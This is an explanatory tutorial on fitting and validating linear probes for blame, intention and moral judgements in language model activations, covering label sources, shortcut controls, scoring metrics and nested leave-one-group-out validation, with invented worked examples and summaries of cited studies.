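# Linear probes for social judgements in language models: training, leave-one-group-out validation and shortcut controls

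## What a linear probe on a language model measures

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a neural network to find out what information they contain. Training the probe does not change the network. Researchers have fitted probes on language models, the systems that produce text in chatbots, for parts of speech, sentiment and the truth of a statement. More recently, they have fitted probes for social judgements, such as whether a person in a story deserves blame, what his motive was and whether he did wrong. Wu and Shi (2026) point out in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* that a model can return the same verdict as a person without inferring the motive that a person would infer. The model's answers alone also cannot show at what stage a difference from human answers arises, which is the main reason for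 examining its activations.

### From a text to a vector, and from a vector to a probability

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how this works in the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Each layer takes the tokens' vectors as input and adds its output to them. The running vector at each token is called the residual stream or, in many papers, the hidden state. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added.

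An activation is the vector in the residual stream at one layer and one token position. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 32 layers, each activation has 4,096 numbers, according to *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026). Part of each layer, called attention, brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at the end of a prompt can contain some information from the whole story before it. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) explain in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* that the model's answer comes from this last vector.

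A linear probe turns an activation h into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose an activation has only three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and training produces w = (0.6, 0.4, −1) and b = 0.3. Then w·h = 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3, adding b gives 0.6, and σ(0.6) is about 0.65. If the label is "blame", the probe puts the probability of blame at 65%. Training adjusts w and b so that p is high for texts with the label and low for texts without it, while the language model's weights stay frozen. The weights w also define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe's output depends only on how far h lies along it.

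The term "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which fitted linear classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many points at once. Similar work on language is slightly older. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces it to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors.

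Alain and Bengio also explained why a probe does not measure information in the strict sense. By information theory, a later layer cannot hold more information about the input than an earlier one when it is computed entirely from that earlier layer. Yet in ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of their probes fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block. The pixels already contained the information needed to classify the image, but in a form that no linear rule could use. A linear probe therefore measures how easily a linear rule can extract a label, which is what decodability means for such a probe. A low score may mean that the information is absent, or that it is present in a form a linear rule cannot recover. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses this distinction.

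### Three targets under one name

A "blame probe" or an "intention probe" takes its meaning from the labels in its training set, and these can come from very different places. Take an invented story:

> Marta manages a café. One evening she switches off the freezer in the back room to save electricity. She does not know that Oskar, who rents the flat upstairs, keeps his insulin in it. By morning the insulin is ruined.

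The same activation can be paired with three kinds of label. The first is a fact that the text describes. Marta switched off the freezer on purpose, so the label for "acted on purpose" is yes. The second is a human label. If eight of ten readers do not blame her, because she could not have known, the majority label is "no blame". The third is the verdict, the judgement that the model itself outputs when a prompt asks for one, which might be "blame". Probes trained on these labels would predict different things, though a paper could call all three probes of "moral judgement".

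The first kind of label needs care, because some apparent facts are already judgements. In what psychologists call the Knobe effect, people call a side effect intentional more readily when it is harmful than when it is beneficial, even if the agent cared equally little in both cases. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave three models short stories of this type and asked them to rate intention from 0 to 10. In one story, a man releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. Before fine-tuning, the models' ratings for good and bad side effects largely overlapped, but after it all three gave higher ratings when the side effect was bad. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, avoid the problem by defining intention in their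 data as concerning the action and never the outcome. Under this rule, Marta switched off the freezer intentionally, and whether she ruined the insulin intentionally is a separate matter.

Human labels and model verdicts often differ. In the same study, the best of 32 models matched the human label exactly in 58% of its answers about responsibility and blame, on a four-level scale. People and models also differ in the motives they attribute. Wu and Shi compared human readers of a whistleblowing story with Gemma 4 12B, a mid-sized open model. The readers named a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues in 8.5 to 16.3% of their answers, depending on the version of the story, while the model did so in 0 to 1% of its completions. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) found that models consistently rated concern for others higher than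 people did, by 1.13 points on a six-point scale, and the wish to harm lower, by 1.07 points.

People's judgements and models' verdicts can also differ in how they respond to changes in the text. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that people think it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models, including the now old GPT-3.5-Turbo, largely rated the two alike. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), adding a remark such as "others have told me I'm wrong" to a narrator's account moved models' verdicts towards blaming the narrator by 4.3 percentage points, even though the remark only reports other people's opinion and does not change the conduct itself.

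A high score does not show that a probe has found the model's own judgement if that judgement usually matches the human label. Suppose that human labels and the model's verdicts agreed in 95 of 100 stories. A probe that recovered the human label perfectly would score 95% as a probe for the model's verdict. Nearly all the evidence about which of the two it had found would come from the five stories where they differ.

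### Decodable, read from the right source, used by the model

Even when the target is settled, a good score can support three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that the label can be decoded, meaning that a probe can recover it from the model's activations on texts outside the training set. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for analysing models internally, classes this as coarse, correlational evidence.

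A stronger claim is that the probe relies on the judgement and not on a string that happens to go with it. If most of the invented stories about Marta ended in "blame", a probe could do well by detecting her name. Liga and colleagues found this problem in features, which are directions that a separate algorithm extracts from a model's hidden states. In one small Llama model, they had found 91 features that were active on moral prompts, but those prompts all ended in "is morally". When they replaced the last word with "typically", the average activation fell from 0.150 to 0.007, although the moral content had not changed. On neutral prompts, it rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when the prompts were changed to end in "morally". The features therefore responded mostly to the word, and a probe trained on the same prompts could have relied on it too. Probes can also memorise labels, so in 2019 Hewitt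 and Liang proposed control tasks, in which they gave words random labels and checked how well a probe learned them.

The strongest claim is that the model uses the information when it produces its answer. Training a probe doesn't test this, because it doesn't involve the model's output. A layer may hold information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Belinkov describes an experiment in which a property was the same in every example of a model's training data, so it could not help with the model's task, but a probe could still learn to predict it from the model's representations. The model may also use the information only slightly. Liga and colleagues could tell from the hidden states whether a phrase raised a moral matter or another kind, such as etiquette. In seven of eight models, removing or exchanging the corresponding direction lowered the preference for the morally better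 phrase by 2 to 11%.

A good score also does not show which direction the model uses. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* compared two ways of deriving directions for sorting the failures of medical language models into three types. The two sets of directions differed in geometry but classified almost equally well, at 51.2% and 51.5%. To show that a model uses a direction, researchers have to intervene, for example by steering, which means adding the direction to the activations and checking whether the output changes. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model gives its verdict on competing answers, whether that verdict depends on the order of presentation. The probes worked on all four models tested, but the paper explicitly claims only that the signal is predictive, not that the models use it.

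A high score at predicting the model's verdict does not by itself show that a probe has found the model's judgement. At the final layer, a probe can recover the verdict almost by construction, because the model computes its answer from the last vector by a step that is itself close to linear, so the probe only restates the output. A high score at an earlier layer is more informative, but the probe may have found one of the considerations behind the judgement rather than the judgement itself.

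### Two ways to score a probe

Plain accuracy is misleading when one label is more common than the other. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracies on each class, so a probe that always gives the same answer scores 50% when there are two classes. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the probe ranks stories. It is the share of all possible pairs of a "blame" story and a "no blame" story in which the probe gives the "blame" story the higher probability, with ties counting as half.

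Six invented stories are enough to compute both. The probe calls a story "blame" when p is above 0.5.

| Story | Model's verdict | Probe's p | Probe's call |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | blame | 0.9 | blame |
| B | blame | 0.8 | blame |
| C | blame | 0.7 | blame |
| D | blame | 0.4 | no blame |
| E | no blame | 0.6 | blame |
| F | no blame | 0.2 | no blame |

The probe classifies four of the six stories correctly, an accuracy of 67%, which is the same as always answering "blame" would give. It classifies three of the four "blame" stories correctly (75%) and one of the two "no blame" stories (50%), so its balanced accuracy is 62.5%. AUROC compares each "blame" story with each "no blame" story, which makes 4 × 2 = 8 pairs. Only the pair of D and E is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875.

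The two scores differ because only balanced accuracy depends on the cut-off. If all six probabilities were halved, their order would stay the same and AUROC would remain 0.875, but every story would fall below 0.5 and balanced accuracy would drop to 50%. AUROC is therefore suited to testing whether the activations separate the classes at all, and balanced accuracy to testing whether a particular probe gives right answers at its cut-off.

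### An invented data set

The worked examples use a larger data set of 480 short stories, and both the data and the results are invented. The stories fall into 12 event settings, such as a shared freezer, a late delivery or a borrowed car, with 40 stories in each. Twenty character names recur across the settings, so Marta may switch off a freezer in one story and return a damaged car in another. Each story's label is a language model's verdict, "blame" or "no blame". Each story also has one activation of 4,096 numbers, the same size as in Llama-3.1-8B.

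A probe on these activations has 4,097 adjustable numbers (4,096 weights and the constant b) and only 480 stories to fit, which is typical of such work. With so many more weights than stories, a linear rule can fit almost any assignment of the two labels, even a random one. Alain and Bengio warned that probe measurements are meaningless in that situation. A perfect score on the training stories is therefore uninformative, and the probe has to be tested on other stories. Since the 40 stories of a setting share a plot and much of their wording, a fair test has to hold out whole settings.

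## Choosing the judgement to label and writing the texts

The 480 invented stories came with labels. In a real study, researchers have to produce the labels, and the method depends on whether the target is a fact the text describes, a judgement people make, or the verdict the model outputs.

### Labels from the design and from raters

When the target is a fact, the writer can set the label by design. For example, he can write one version of the freezer story in which Marta knows about the insulin and another in which she does not. The label "knew" is right for the first version and wrong for the second, whatever anyone thinks of her. When the target is a judgement, the writer can only guess the label, because a story written to invite blame may strike half of its readers as bad luck.

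Labels for human judgements therefore have to come from raters. Several people answer the same question about each text, and the researchers fix in advance how many must agree. The ratings also show which questions people can answer consistently. Liga and colleagues asked five annotators to compare two versions of a short phrase, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Alpha was 0.977 for which version was better, but only 0.335 for how much worse the other one was. People can agree on which version is better and still disagree about the size of the difference, so a probe trained on ratings of that size would partly be fitting their disagreement.

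### Reading a verdict from the model's output

The simplest way to get a model's verdict is to record its answer. Models usually draw each token at random from a probability distribution, so the answer can change from one run to the next. If "blame" has a probability of 55%, a single draw gives the opposite label 45% of the time. Always taking the most probable answer removes this variation, but a story at 55% then gets the same label as a story at 99%. Repeated sampling shows which answers are stable. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, did this for factual statements, keeping only those that both of their models answered correctly in all three attempts.

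If the answer is a digit, researchers can read the probability of every digit just before the model answers. They rescale these probabilities to add up to 1 and use them as weights in an average of the digits. In the invented example below, the prompt asks for blame on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Story | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most probable | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezer | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.20 |
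| Late delivery | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0 | 4 | 3.20 |
| Borrowed car | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 4 | 3.20 |

The most probable digit is the same for all three stories, while the mean is different for the freezer story. However, the mean gives the delivery and car stories the same score, even though the model's answers about the car are split between no blame and a great deal of blame. The method also needs a model that answers immediately. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the digit probabilities depend on that reasoning, and the researchers have to average over several runs.

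Liga and colleagues scored words similarly, by adding up the probabilities of 14 positive words, such as "acceptable" and "right", and subtracting those of 14 negative ones. This works only if the model is likely to continue the prompt with such a word. A small Llama model put only 2 to 16% of its probability on evaluative words when the prompt didn't include "morally". Adding two example sentences before the prompt, one calling a sunny day good and one calling a flat tire bad, raised this to between 31 and 63%.

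### Scores from pairwise choices, and a study of task preference

Researchers can also show the model two stories, ask which character deserves more blame, and repeat this over many pairs. They then fit one score μ to each story so that the scores reproduce the choices. In a Thurstonian model, a standard way of doing this,

P(A chosen over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the model picks story A over B in 84% of comparisons and B over C in 69%. The score differences are then about 1.0 and 0.5, so A should beat C by 1.5, which corresponds to 93%. Only differences enter the formula, so the scores have no natural zero. The story with the lowest score may still be one in which the model blames the character, and the scores alone cannot supply a cut-off between "blame" and "no blame".

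The 480 invented stories would make 114,960 pairs, but not all of them need to be compared. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an early report of the project by Gilg and colleagues, describes an algorithm that favours pairs with close current scores and needs about 15 comparisons per item. At that rate, 3,600 comparisons would be enough, since each one counts for two stories.

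Gilg and colleagues applied the method to a model's choice of tasks. They showed two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, pairs of tasks in random order and let each model choose which one to complete. The 6,000 tasks came from five collections and included real user requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. From the choices they fitted a score for each task, called a utility. They trained a ridge probe, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, to predict the utility from the activation at the end of a prompt containing only that task. They used 4,000 tasks to fit the probe, 1,000 to set the penalty and 1,000 to test the probe. The utilities for the test came from a separate round of choices, so chance errors in the first round could not raise the probe's test score.

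On held-out tasks, the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. Leaving out each of 14 topics in turn and testing on the missing one gave correlations of 0.834 for Gemma and 0.872 for Qwen. The probe therefore relied on more than a list of favoured topics, and it also beat a probe trained on the output of a separate text encoder. After instructions such as "you adore cheese", the change in the probe's score for the affected tasks correlated at about 0.95 with the change in how often the model chose them. In Gemma, adding the probe's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from the other's could move the first task's share of choices from about 1% to about 99%, depending on the sign and strength. The same intervention had no comparable effect in Qwen.

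An item's utility also depends on the other items in the pool. When the researchers removed Alpaca, one of the five collections, and repeated the fit, the new Gemma utilities for the remaining items correlated at 0.931 with the old ones. However, the cosine between the new and old probe directions was only 0.705 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular).

Task preference is not a social judgement like blame, because it concerns what the model will do next rather than what somebody else has done. One of the characters that the researchers told Gemma to play prefers whatever takes the least effort, so utilities fitted to that character's choices would carry little information about blame. Without such a prompt, Gemma's least preferred tasks were harmful requests, so its utilities may well correlate with wrongness over part of the task pool. The study shows how to turn choices into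 labels and test a probe on them, but a blame probe would need choices about blame.

### Texts in which no word gives the label away

A minimal pair consists of two texts that differ in one small respect that determines the label, as in the two freezer stories, where Marta either "knows" or "does not know" about the insulin. Such a pair controls for the plot and the name, but not for the edit itself. If every blameless version contains "does not", a probe can reach a perfect score by detecting the negation. The author can prevent this by writing other pairs in which the negation makes the conduct worse, as when a driver does not check his mirror.

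A stricter design makes the label depend on a combination of facts. In another invented story, Tomas has borrowed Ines's car and knows what she needs it for the next morning. A mechanic can repair the tank only when it is empty.

| | Tomas returns it with a full tank | Tomas returns it with an empty tank |
|---|---|---|
| Ines needs it for a long drive | no blame | blame |
| Ines needs it for a repair to the tank | blame | no blame |

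Each phrase occurs once with each label, so no single phrase predicts the label. A rule that adds up fixed weights for the phrases can get three of the four versions right, but never all four. A linear probe can get all four right only if the model has already combined the two facts in the activation.

Length can also reveal the label. Liga and colleagues found that in an earlier set of 73 moral pairs, the two versions differed in token count in 26 or 27 pairs, depending on the model's tokenizer. One analysis seemed to show two kinds of internal processing, but the kind depended only on whether the worse version had more tokens. This held in all 665 combinations of model and pair. In their new pairs, both versions have the same number of tokens in every model. The frame (the fixed text around the story) should also be the same for both classes. If every prompt ends in the same question, the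 final token is the same for "blame" and "no blame" texts.

Each name must occur equally often with both labels. The invented data set allows an exact balance because each setting has 40 stories, enough for one minimal pair for each of the 20 names. But its labels are the model's verdicts, which may differ from the ones the author planned. If the model blames Marta in 18 of her 24 stories and Oskar in 6 of his, the name predicts the label. The researchers should therefore count the labels for each name again after collecting the verdicts.

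Finally, the text should not state the answer. "Guilty" and "innocent" state it directly, and "accidentally" comes close. Liga and colleagues excluded from their phrases every word that their score counted as an answer.

### The moral minimal pairs

The study by Liga and colleagues shows how much these precautions can change a conclusion. The prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" has a moral subject, requires a judgement of conduct and contains the word "morally". Any of these three features could activate a component that appears to respond to morality. To separate them, Liga and colleagues wrote 282 new pairs of short phrases in three categories. The phrases in a moral pair differ in matters such as harm or honesty (comforting or mocking a crying child). Those in a normative pair differ by a non-moral standard (prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or the quality of evidence),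 as in greeting or avoiding the host at a party. Descriptive pairs concern a thing or a situation, such as a harvest, and involve no judgement of anyone's conduct.

Five annotators rated 242 of the pairs without knowing that the pairs had intended categories. For each pair, they chose the better version, said whether the choice involved judging someone's conduct, and rated from 0 to 3 how far each of the five standards applied. A pair was kept if at least four annotators chose the intended version and at least four gave answers that matched the intended category. Its median moral rating also had to be at least 2 for a moral pair and at most 1 for any other. This left 227 pairs: 80 moral, 107 normative and 40 descriptive. All 15 rejected pairs failed on category, mostly because a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended one. None failed on the choice of better version, so checking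 that choice alone would have kept all 15.

The researchers tested seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions, all with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each phrase appeared after the same two example sentences, once followed by "is morally" and once by "is". The researchers wrote down their hypotheses and planned analyses before running any model on the new pairs.

They first examined attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. For each head, they ran the model on the worse phrase with that head's output copied from the better phrase and measured how far the answer moved. They had used the earlier pairs to pick ten heads in each model that seemed specific to moral prompts. On the new pairs, these heads contributed to both moral judgements, such as those about theft, and normative ones, such as those about bad manners. When the prompt contained "morally", the heads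 accounted for the same share of the total effect for both kinds of judgement (a moral-to-normative ratio of 1.00, with a 97.5% interval from 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90. With it, removing the heads' output reduced the preference for the better phrase by a median of 23% on moral pairs and 28% on normative pairs.

The heads may have an even wider role. In a later test, the researchers added descriptive pairs about a person, such as winning or losing a raffle, which did not concern anyone's conduct. When the word "morally" was left out, the heads carried the same share on these pairs as on normative pairs. The results also depend partly on how the models give their verdicts. When they had to choose between options labelled A and B, removing the ten heads had a larger effect than removing any of the random sets of ten in only six or seven of the 14 models.

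The features behaved differently. They come from a sparse autoencoder, an algorithm that approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few features from a large learned set. The researchers had 14 such sets, covering seven of the models. In one set, swapping "morally" and "typically" had already suggested that the features picked out as moral follow the last word, and the new pairs confirmed this in all 14. With "morally" at the end, descriptive phrases activated these features 70 to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did. Without the word, activation on moral phrases fell to between 1 and 33% of its former level. Ending with "ethically" produced about four fifths of the activation that "morally" did, and "socially" about half. "Morally speaking" at the start of the sentence had almost no effect, so the word's position also mattered, because the researchers read the features at the last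 token. These results do not mean that the models hold no information about moral content, because the autoencoders captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair.

### Probes trained on moral against neutral texts

A probe trained only on moral and neutral texts could succeed by detecting a cue word, a judgement by any standard, moral or not, or just something good or bad happening to a person, and its accuracy would not show which. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trained probes of this kind, one for each of six moral themes such as care and loyalty. The dataset had 240 pairs, each made of a moral sentence and a neutral one on a similar topic. A language model wrote the pairs, and automatic checks removed those with telling keywords or very unequal lengths. In the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 1B, every probe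 reached 100% accuracy at some layer and none fell below 87.5% at any layer, though the test sets had only about 16 sentences per theme. Accuracy was high even at the earliest layer, where the model has combined little of the context, which suggests that individual words were enough.

The choice of neutral texts also affects the direction that a probe finds. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with six non-moral contrasts, such as tense and sentiment. Their directions had an average cosine of 0.013 with one another when each contrast had its own matched neutral sentences. The average rose to 0.53 when all six used the same 40 neutral sentences, because the directions then shared whatever distinguished the non-neutral texts from that pool. The six moral directions had an average cosine of 0.26, which Reblitz-Richardson takes as a sign of a shared moral component. However, Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges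 that the study lacks an important control, a set of emotionally charged but non-moral texts, so the shared component may reflect emotion rather than morality.

The training texts should include examples of the rival explanations. Liga and colleagues trained a linear classifier on phrases covering all their standards, then tested it on 23 new pairs that differed only in who bore the consequences. In one pair, the phrases described driving off without fastening "your child's seatbelt" and "your own seatbelt". The classifier picked out the moral phrase in 90% of cases, so it had not relied on the topic alone. For blame, the comparison texts should include harm that nobody could have foreseen, rudeness without harm, and plain misfortune.

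### What to record for every text

Each story needs a record before anyone extracts an activation, as in these two invented entries:

| Story | Setting | Template | Name | Source | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 017 | shared freezer | T2 | Marta | written by hand | P009 |
| 018 | shared freezer | T2 | Marta | written by hand | P009 |

The setting determines which stories to hold out together. The pair number keeps two almost identical texts on the same side of a split, so that the probe is not tested on a near copy of a training story. The template identifies the sentence pattern, which may recur in several settings, so holding out a setting does not necessarily hold out its wording. The name lets researchers check whether labels are balanced across names. The source shows whether a person, a particular language model or an existing collection supplied the text. If a language model wrote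 most of the "blame" stories and people wrote the rest, a probe could separate the two classes by style alone. If researchers fix these groupings before seeing the scores, they also cannot pick the one that makes the probe look best.

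## Extracting the activations and fitting the probe

Once the texts have labels, researchers run the language model on each prompt and save its activations. They then choose a token position and a layer and fit the probe. If the test stories influence any of these choices, the score will be too high.

### Which token to read

An activation can depend only on the text up to its own position, because attention does not use later tokens. The prompt in the following table is a story followed by a question about blame.

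| Position | Text the activation can depend on |
|---|---|
| Last token of the story | the story, but not the question |
| Last token of the prompt | the story and the question |
| Token just before the answer, if the model reasons first | the story, the question and the model's own reasoning |
| Mean over the story's tokens | a mixture, from the first word alone to the whole story |

If the model answers immediately, the last prompt token is also the position that predicts the answer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) took activations at this position for 100 prompts about conflicting values, before the model had written any of its response. If the model reasons first, the two positions differ. Yu and colleagues asked models to reason step by step and recorded the activation that predicts the level of blame. By then, a model may have written that Marta could not have known about the insulin,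 and a probe for foreknowledge could simply recover that sentence. Yu and colleagues also ran the analysis at an earlier token.

Researchers can also combine several token positions (pooling). *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists the usual methods. A mean probe averages w·h over all tokens, a max probe takes the highest value, and an attention probe learns how much weight each token should get. Suppose w·h is 0.1, 0.2, 2.5, 0 and 0.2 for the five tokens of a sentence. The last token gives 0.2, the mean is 0.6 and the maximum is 2.5. The maximum depends on a single token, which helps to find one dangerous sentence in a long conversation. Using the maximum is risky when probing for blame, because that token may just be a word like "careless".

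*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues for pooling on the grounds that each activation holds a compressed version of the earlier text, so several together can recover information that no single one keeps. The results are mixed. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), averaging over the last five or ten tokens sometimes did slightly better than using the last token on one data set, but often did worse on another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that performance fell when it applied a direction fitted at the last token to every token and kept the maximum. As the paper notes, this shows only that the direction does not transfer to other positions. A direction fitted on all tokens might have done better.

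### Which layers to record

One run of the model produces the activations of every layer, so there is little reason to save only some of them. For the 480 invented stories, saving 4,096 numbers from each of 32 layers takes about 126 megabytes at two bytes per number. Fitting a probe on every layer takes longer, and *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) used twelve evenly spaced layers per model instead.

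The final layer is rarely the best choice. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) fitted probes on ten models for 58 properties of words, such as how pleasant a word is and at what age people learn it. After they subtracted the same probe's score on shuffled labels from each score, the final layer was never the best for any combination of model and property. Scores also varied more across layers and peaked later when the models received a word alone than when they received it in a sentence. A claim that a model represents something "at layer 20" therefore holds only for a particular way of extracting the activations.

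A probe can also combine all the layers. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) trained one classifier on each of 31 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, then another on their outputs. This avoids choosing a layer, but the result no longer corresponds to a single direction in a single layer.

### Standardising and fitting

The entries of an activation can differ greatly in scale. Researchers therefore usually standardise them, by subtracting the entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

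z_j = (h_j − m_j) / s_j.

If an entry has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, standardising it turns a value of 3 into 2. The means and standard deviations must come from the training stories alone, because otherwise the test stories help determine the probe's input. For the same reason, principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the entries with a smaller number of combinations that keep most of the variation, must be fitted on the training stories alone.

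For two classes, the usual method is logistic regression with an L2 penalty. It finds the w and b that minimise

−(1/N) Σ [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)] + α‖w‖²,

where N is the number of training stories, y_i is 1 for "blame" and 0 for "no blame", p_i = σ(w·z_i + b), and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. If the probe gives a story a 65% probability of blame, that story adds 0.43 to the sum when the label is "blame" and 1.05 when it is "no blame". The number α sets the strength of the penalty. Some software asks for its inverse, C, so that a small C means a strong penalty. If one label is more common, researchers can give the rarer class more weight, as Yu and colleagues did, so that both classes count equally.

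For graded labels, such as a mean blame rating from 1 to 5, ridge regression minimises the squared errors with the same penalty:

(1/N) Σ (y_i − w·z_i − b)² + α‖w‖².

Standardising matters for both methods because the penalty treats all weights alike. An entry with small values would need a large weight to affect the prediction, and the penalty would shrink that weight even if the entry separated the classes well.

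### The difference of means

A simpler method, which needs no iterative fitting, is to average the activations of the "blame" stories and the "no blame" stories separately and use the difference between the two averages as w. The cut-off lies halfway between the averages. Because this method is quick to compute, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) used it to compare all 32 layers of a model, and ran logistic regression as a check.

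The method ignores how the entries of an activation vary together within a class. In the invented example below, each activation has two entries. The first is the sum of the effects of blame and story length, and the second depends only on length.

| Label | Activation | Score with w = (2, 0) | Score with w = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| blame | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| blame | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| no blame | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
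| no blame | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0). With a cut-off of 0, this direction classifies two of the four stories correctly. Logistic regression can find a direction such as (1, −1), which subtracts the effect of length and classifies all four correctly. However, it has to learn from the data which variation to subtract, and with 480 stories and 4,096 entries it may subtract chance patterns instead. The difference of means is less prone to this error, so it is a useful comparison even when logistic regression is the main method.

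### Why training accuracy is worthless

There are eight ways to assign two labels to three points, and if the points do not lie on one line, a straight line can separate the classes in every case. With four points, at least one assignment cannot be separated this way. The four versions of the story about Tomas and the borrowed car are an example if the two facts about the tank and the trip are used as coordinates.

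In d dimensions, a linear rule can separate up to d + 1 points under any labelling if the points are in general position, which means that no three lie on a line, no four in a plane, and so on. To see why, set a target t_i of +1 for every "blame" story and −1 for every other story, and look for a w and b with

w·h_i + b = t_i for every story i.

For the invented data, this gives 480 equations with 4,097 unknowns. When the points are in general position, these equations have a solution whatever the targets are. The probe would therefore reach 100% accuracy on the training stories even if the labels depended on whether a story's number was odd. Even with 8,194 stories, twice the number of unknowns, a linear rule could still separate a random labelling half the time. *From Behavior to Mechanism* had the same problem with 100 examples and 8,192 entries, so it scored its probes only on examples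 outside the training set.

The penalty affects which of the many perfect solutions the probe ends up near, although training accuracy remains uninformative. Without a penalty, logistic regression on separable data has no best solution, because doubling the weights of a perfect rule always reduces the error term further. The penalty counters this by growing with the squares of the weights. Suppose the two classes differ by 2 in one entry and by only 0.1 in another. To create a gap of 1 between their scores, the probe needs a weight of 0.5 on the first entry or 10 on the second, and the squares of these weights are 0.25 and 100. The penalty thus favours directions in which the classes differ substantially over those that fit small chance differences in the training stories. A small α lets the probe fit the training data closely, and as α grows, the probe's direction approaches the difference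 of means of the standardised activations.

### Choosing the layer and the penalty without the test stories

The best α and the best layer vary between data sets, so researchers have to try several of each. If they report the combination with the highest test score, part of that score is luck. Suppose no layer of a 36-layer model contains any information about the label, so every probe has a true accuracy of 50%. On 40 test stories, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about 7.9 percentage points. The highest of 36 independent results averages about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer would score about 67%. With 480 test stories, it would still score about 55%.

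The inflation is usually smaller with real layers, which are not independent because each one adds to the same residual stream. *Character Information in Language Models* compared the peak layer's accuracy with that of a layer chosen on other data, and found a difference of 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that choosing settings did not inflate its scores, but it compared a nested choice of the number of dimensions with a fixed value of eight, which shows little about the effect of picking the best value.

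In a nested loop, the outer loop holds out one event setting for testing, and the inner loop selects the layer and the penalty using only the remaining settings.

```
for each setting S:
    test  = stories in S
    train = all other stories
    for each layer L and penalty α:
        for each setting T in train:
            fit   = train without T
            check = stories in T
            compute means and deviations on fit
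            standardise fit and check with them
            train the probe on fit, score it on check
        average the scores over all T
    choose the L and α with the best average
    compute means and deviations on train
    standardise train and test with them
    train the probe on train with the chosen L and α
    score it once on test
report the average test score
```

With 12 settings, 32 layers and five penalties, the inner loop fits 12 × 11 × 32 × 5 = 21,120 probes. It also holds out whole settings, because otherwise it would tend to select layers and penalties that help the probe recognise a familiar plot. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) similarly grouped its inner splits by question.

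The selected layer may differ between outer splits. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, trained probes to predict whether a model's code would pass its tests before the model wrote it. He used the last eight of 36 layers, 444 programming tasks and 50 random outer splits. The inner loop selected layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in eight. The AUROC on the outer test sets was 0.881, which measures the whole procedure, including layer selection, rather than layer 30 alone. The choice of layer hardly mattered, since the eight layers' cross-validated scores ranged only from 0.873 to 0.878. Because layers 29 and 30 are at the lower edge of the range he recorded, an earlier layer might have done as well or better.

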